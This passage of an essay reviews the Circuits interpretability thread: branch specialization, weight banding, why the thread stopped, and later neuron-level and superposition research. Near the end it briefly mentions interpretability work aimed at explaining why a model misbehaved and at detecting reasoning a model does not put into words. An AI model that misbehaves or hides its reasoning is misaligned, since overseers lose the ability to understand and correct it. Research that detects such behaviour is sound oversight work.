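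Modern language models provide another natural test, because each layer contains several attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. The heads in a layer work in parallel and don't receive one another's output until the network combines them, so they fit the definition of a branch. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of each head's weights throughout the training of a two-layer language model. The heads started out alike and then diverged, and those that ended up with the same function developed similarly. Two heads that continue repeated sequences had almost identical overall scores, but one had become more important for computer code. A self-reinforcing process would produce this pattern, but other processes might too, and tracking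 the heads can't show what made them diverge.

### Groups in networks without branches

Voss and colleagues' second claim starts from evidence that branches specialize consistently. They report that AlexNet's split between colour and black-and-white detectors recurs when they retrain the network, when they divide the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they train those models on Places, a dataset of scenes. They don't say how many networks they trained, and Tamura's variant of AlexNet showed exceptions. They also report anecdotally that branches specializing in curves seem quite common.

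Unbranched networks form colour detectors and striped edge detectors too. Voss and colleagues reason that if the features are the same, the weights between them probably are as well. An ordinary network might then contain two groups of features that are only weakly connected to each other, and when someone adds branches, each group would "latch onto" one.

To test this, they applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers of an InceptionV1, which have no branches. This method breaks a table of numbers into simple patterns, each of which gives a score to every neuron in both layers. Neurons with similar scores tend to connect to the same partners. The largest pattern, as measured by its singular value, separated colour from black-and-white, both in a network trained on ImageNet and in one trained on Places. The next largest seemed to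 follow frequency, or how fine the detail a neuron responds to is.

A small example shows what the method can detect. Here two neurons in one layer connect mainly to two in the next, and the other two pairs do the same:

| First-layer neuron | To neuron 1 | To neuron 2 | To neuron 3 | To neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
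| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The singular values are 1.9, 1.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The pattern with the largest value gives every neuron the same score and reflects only the average weight. The second pattern gives neurons 1 and 2 a positive score and neurons 3 and 4 a negative one, which is the grouping we are looking for. Subtracting the average weight, 0.475, from every entry removes the first pattern, so the grouping then has the largest singular value.

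Voss and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted an average, though they call the method "weight PCA" in their credits, and principal component analysis normally includes that step. This matters because in a table without negative numbers, the largest pattern never needs scores of opposite sign. If they left the average in, colour might come first only because colour neurons have stronger or weaker connections overall.

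Even with the average removed, a main axis of variation is weaker evidence than separate modules, because the method finds a largest pattern in almost any table. Suppose instead that the four neurons lie evenly spaced along a line, and that the weight between two of them falls with distance, from 0.9 at the same position to 0.6 one step away, 0.3 two steps away and 0 three steps away. After centring, the largest pattern again gives neurons 1 and 2 positive scores and neurons 3 and 4 negative ones. Yet there is no boundary between the two pairs, since neuron 2 connects as strongly to neuron 3 as to neuron 1.

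Béna and Goodman's *Q*, applied to the strengths of the weights, is 0.39 for the table with two blocks and 0.21 for the graded one. Voss and colleagues report neither such a score nor the singular values, so their result could reflect either two groups or a gradual change from colour to black-and-white.

"Branch Specialization" predicts that if frequency is the next largest factor after colour, a layer with more than two branches should split by both. The paper tests this with a small ImageNet model whose first layer has four branches. These specialized in high-frequency black-and-white, mid-frequency mostly black-and-white, mid-frequency colour and low-frequency colour features. This is the best evidence for the claim, because the prediction came from unbranched networks and held in a branched one. However, it is only one model, judged by eye. Colour and frequency also overlap in the result,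 with no low-frequency black-and-white branch and no high-frequency colour branch, so a single graded axis cut into four would look much the same.

All of this concerns the first layers of a network, so it doesn't show that an unbranched version of mixed3b would keep its curve features in a separate group. Later studies of deeper layers have had mixed results, partly because researchers looked for groups that serve a task or a category instead of groups of similar features.

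Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained unbranched networks with three hidden layers on five related arithmetic tasks. They scored each layer by how concentrated its weights' influence was on particular tasks. After ordinary training, the median scores were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 from the first layer to the last. Adding a penalty that drives unneeded weights to zero raised the deepest layer's score to 0.883, while the first layer stayed weakly specialized. In these networks, then, clear groups formed when training penalized connections and were not simply there already for branches to reveal. They formed mostly at the opposite end of the network from the one that Voss and colleagues examined.

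Groups of weights may also lack distinct functions. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, report that training a network to cluster its weights into preset groups fails to give those groups meaningful roles. They made groups of neurons compete for each image instead, and only the most active group passed on its output. Related categories then went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. They warn that this competition can reinforce itself until one group handles every image, so they added a term to the training objective that rewards balanced use.

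Large language models show a stronger division of labour without any such objective. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task. The neurons for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. They also cite work by Dobs and colleagues, in which image networks trained on faces and objects divided into two subnetworks without being explicitly trained to.

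These results make it more plausible that networks organise themselves into modules without being split into branches. But Han and colleagues define a module as the neurons a task depends on, and neurons for different domains are in the same layers. They didn't measure whether the neurons in a module connect mainly to one another, as Voss and colleagues' claim requires. A closer test would be to find groups of features in the weights of an unbranched layer, then train a branched version and see whether the same features end up in the same branch.

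The neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, in a comment published with *Branch Specialization*, found it striking that specialization appears without rules specific to each branch. Many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. If artificial networks are a guide, they suggest, the critical step may be whatever first separates the pathways, such as the visual streams for identifying objects and for locating them. Voss and colleagues mention a similar parallel in V2, an area of the primate visual cortex with some stripes sensitive to orientation or brightness and others to colour. As "researchers without expertise in neuroscience", however, they are uncertain how useful the connection is. Their caution is sensible, since AlexNet's matching halves fit Nolan and Hawes's description much better than InceptionV1's unequal branches do.

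## What the Circuits thread left undone, and why it stopped

"Branch Specialization" was the eighth of nine articles in the Circuits thread, which ended three days later. Olah and colleagues opened the series with "Zoom In" on 10 March 2020, and three more articles followed that year. The other five came out in just over ten weeks in 2021. "High-Low Frequency Detectors", about neurons that respond where fine detail gives way to coarse, appeared on 27 January. "Curve Circuits", by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, followed on 30 January, and "Visualizing Weights", by Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, on 4 February. "Branch Specialization" appeared two months later, on 5 April, and an article on weight banding followed on 8 April.

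The two April articles moved from single neurons and small circuits to patterns spanning a whole branch or layer. Among the earlier articles, the one on equivariance had gone furthest in that direction. Equivariance means that a network learns many transformed copies of one feature, such as ten curve detectors at different angles. The weights that build the copies have a matching symmetry, so someone who understands one curve detector largely understands the other nine.

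### Stripes in the last layer

In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) described a pattern that Schubert had found by accident and taken for a bug. A neuron in the last convolutional layer has weights for several positions and hundreds of channels, too many to display directly. The group compressed the channels to three and showed those as red, green and blue, making a small picture for each neuron. In three common classifiers, InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, the pictures in the last layer were nearly all horizontal stripes. A filter with horizontal stripes distinguishes above from below but ignores left and right.

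The suspected cause was global average pooling, a step that many classifiers apply after their last convolutional layer. It replaces each channel's map, here 7 by 7 positions, with its average, so the classifying layer receives how much of a feature the image contains but not where it was. A neuron that fires only for fur *above* grass would still pass on some information about position, because its average depends on how the two are arranged. Petrov and colleagues proposed that the stripes are a learned way to preserve vertical information before pooling discards it.

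To test this, they built a simpler network that reliably produced stripes, then changed one thing at a time. Its pooling step produces 512 averages, each connected to all 1,001 outputs, so the classifying layer normally has about half a million weights.

| Change to the simple network | Weights in the classifying layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 million | Horizontal stripes |
| Training images rotated by 90 degrees | 0.5 million | Vertical stripes |
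| Pooling removed | 25.1 million | No stripes |
| Each row averaged separately, which keeps vertical position | 3.6 million | Stripes gone from the last layer but clear in the one before |

In the rotation test, the stripes turned with the photographs, which rules out a numerical fault. The stripes therefore come from something in the images that makes vertical position useful, presumably that most photographs have the ground at the bottom. Several other changes left the stripes in place.

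Petrov and colleagues then retrained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch. Rotation had the expected effect in all three, and removing the pooling step eliminated the stripes in all but VGG19. In the standard design of VGG19, that step only halves the height and width of each map, so the layers after it still receive information about vertical position. If the group used that design, removing the step should make little difference, but then it is unclear why VGG19 had stripes at all.

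This is better causal evidence than "Branch Specialization" offers. Voss and colleagues showed that the pattern recurs in retrained networks, but they didn't vary filter size or bottleneck width, or test their feedback loop. The banding experiments have weaknesses too. Removing the pooling step also gave the classifying layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted, fitting its training images at the expense of new ones. The row-by-row version, a milder change, moved the stripes to an earlier layer, which surprised the group and doesn't follow from the simple version of their explanation. The experiments establish fairly well when stripes form, but the stripes' purpose remains a hypothesis.

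Petrov and colleagues couldn't say whether banding is good or bad for a network, and they had no advice for designers. But they called the small scale of circuits research one of its major limitations and hoped that structures like banding would help address it. They gave no sign in the article that they meant it to be the last in the thread.

### Work that never appeared

The clearest gap is the third article on curves. The group began with a single paper on curve detectors and later divided it into three, covering what the neurons respond to, how the network builds them, and how they compare across models. The first two came out in June 2020 and January 2021, but the comparison doesn't appear to have been published anywhere. It would have tested one of the thread's three opening claims, that similar features form in different networks, and could also have tested the impression that branches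 specializing in curves are common. In a 2023 essay, Olah still thought that many vision features recur across models, but the essay sets out hopes for the field, not a systematic comparison of curve detectors.

A second promised article concerned the limits of a shortcut, multiplying the weights of successive layers together without setting negative values to zero in between. *Visualizing Weights* gives a case where this fails. Let *a* be the amount of fine detail on one side of a boundary and *b* the amount on the other. One neuron computes *a* − *b* and another *b* − *a*, each replacing negative results with zero. A boundary detector adds the two, and its output is

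max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*) = |*a* − *b*|,

so it responds whichever side is finer. Without the zeroing, the sum is (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *a*) = 0, and the boundary detector seems to have no connection to fine detail at all. This happens with neuron 345 of mixed3b.

The group knew of several remedies, such as finding the strongest effect one neuron can have on another, or measuring the effect on many images and looking for the main cases. They left these "for a future article", which never appeared in the thread. The omission matters for branches because the group used this shortcut to read the weights behind their bottlenecks.

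The largest piece of unfinished work was the catalogue of neurons, which stopped a little over a tenth of the way through InceptionV1. Bozoukov and Gorton have since examined later layers, but neither set out to classify every neuron. The nearest substitute is a browsable version of InceptionV1 that Cammarata released in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He called it the first non-trivial network he felt he mostly understood. But it is a retrained network with changes to the architecture, so we can't use it to determine which families the remaining neurons of the original belong to.

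*Weight Banding* ends with a list of follow-up experiments the group had discussed but not run, and the group doesn't appear to have published results for them since. The thread's front page still says to expect more articles and offers small projects to newcomers. Outside interest was growing while the thread was active. Its open chat channel had more than 300 members when the first curve article came out and more than 600 by the second.

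### Why it stopped

None of the thread's authors appears to have explained publicly why it ended. The usual assumption is that it ended because Distill did. On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite. Its volunteer editors were burnt out. They had sometimes spent 50 hours or more improving a single submission, and they found it hard to champion authors they might later have to reject. They also no longer believed a journal was the right way to support this kind of article, and thought most authors would do better to self-publish. Distill now calls the hiatus indefinite and accepts no submissions.

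But the July statement made an exception for threads, which could "continue to add to their exploration". The Circuits authors could therefore have continued, but they published nothing more in the thread. By then it had been silent for 85 days, but its first five articles had appeared an average of 81 days apart, so the gap is weak evidence that the thread was already over, though it is sometimes taken that way.

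The hiatus may still have affected the thread informally. Olah and Cammarata, two of the thread's main authors, were among the four people who drafted the hiatus statement, in which they described their own editorial team's exhaustion. A Distill article took a great deal of work even for people who knew the format. Distill also acknowledged that critics saw articles by its editors as a kind of corruption, and that it had held some back for this reason. The exception allowing threads to continue solved neither problem, so burnout could have ended the thread, but this evidence doesn't show that it did.

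Another explanation is that the group broke up. When *Zoom In* appeared, all six of its authors worked at OpenAI. Olah subsequently moved to Anthropic, and in a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he described having led OpenAI's interpretability team. Losing its leader would have slowed the project. But the breakup can't be the whole explanation, because Cammarata, the lead author of both published curve articles, was still doing interpretability research at OpenAI in 2023. If departures had been the only obstacle, the third curve article would have been the most likely of the remaining articles to be published.

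The thread may also have stopped because its researchers continued the project on language models instead of InceptionV1. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI used language models to explain the neurons of other language models. Olah had already switched to language models at Anthropic, where he and new colleagues started the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021. A transformer is the type of network behind modern language models. The new series kept the Circuits name and much of the old series' style, and applied the same approach to models that were becoming far more important than image classifiers.

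Polysemantic neurons, which Gorton describes as a roadblock for the original project, gave the Circuits researchers a scientific reason to leave it. Within the group, Cammarata has come closest to explaining why the thread stopped. He writes that the field began by studying neurons directly and gave this up because networks seemed to be "tangled knots", and that almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. But he is explaining a change in the whole field, and doesn't say that this is why the thread stopped.

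The obstacle alone doesn't fit the timing very well, since *Zoom In* had described it a year before the last article. It fits better given that the group's detailed studies of neuron families came from the relatively clean early layers, and continuing would have meant going deeper, where the mixtures get worse. The dates don't prove why the thread stopped, but the evidence is most consistent with several causes at once: the easier material was running out, the leading researchers had a more pressing subject, and the journal that had supported the format was closing.

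### Larger structure after the thread

Olah returned to the question raised by the last two articles in *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023), where he quoted the passage from "Branch Specialization" that compares circuits to tiny veins and asks whether networks have organs. He saw the main result about branches as a sign of hope but not "a very satisfying solution". It requires a designer to build the branches in, and it breaks down in later layers, probably because of superposition.

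He preferred the article's smaller experiment on unbranched networks because it places neurons along several axes, whereas two branches can only divide them into two groups. He argued that such a map should exist as long as related features connect more strongly to each other than to unrelated ones.

Superposition would hide this structure, because features that share neurons interfere least when they are unrelated, so a network does best to combine unrelated features. A map based on neurons would then place car features next to dog features even if the underlying features were organised. Olah expected the structure to become visible once researchers could undo the superposition, including in language models, where superposition is extensive.

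Sparse autoencoders have since made a partial test possible in InceptionV1. Most of the features that Gorton separated with them in mixed5b were still spread across the branches. If this result holds up, superposition alone does not explain why no clear division between branches was visible in the late layers.

Cammarata now disputes that superposition was the problem. In 2019 he and Olah found the car-and-dog circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination back out, although the hypothesis requires one to, and that he has never seen a second example. He blames the unreadable late layers on faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. After he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer.

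That is a striking improvement, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the original, because a better architecture might also reduce superposition. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, the group could have kept reading it neuron by neuron, and researchers can look for larger structure there without first undoing superposition.

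Work on language models gives the neuron-by-neuron approach some support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe neurons, which removes much of the manual labour that slowed the original plan. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 models. For each token (a word or part of a word), larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a person studying a larger model has more neurons to track and still needs some higher level of organisation.

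Meanwhile, two of the leading interpretability teams have turned away from complete reverse engineering. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team would concentrate on problems that bear directly on the safe development of advanced AI. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved or detecting reasoning that it doesn't put into words.

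Lindsey also lists new research that describes "model cognition at different levels of abstraction". Like the search for organs, this research looks for units larger than a single feature. But it studies model cognition, while the work on branch specialization and weight banding studies how training arranges neurons and weights.
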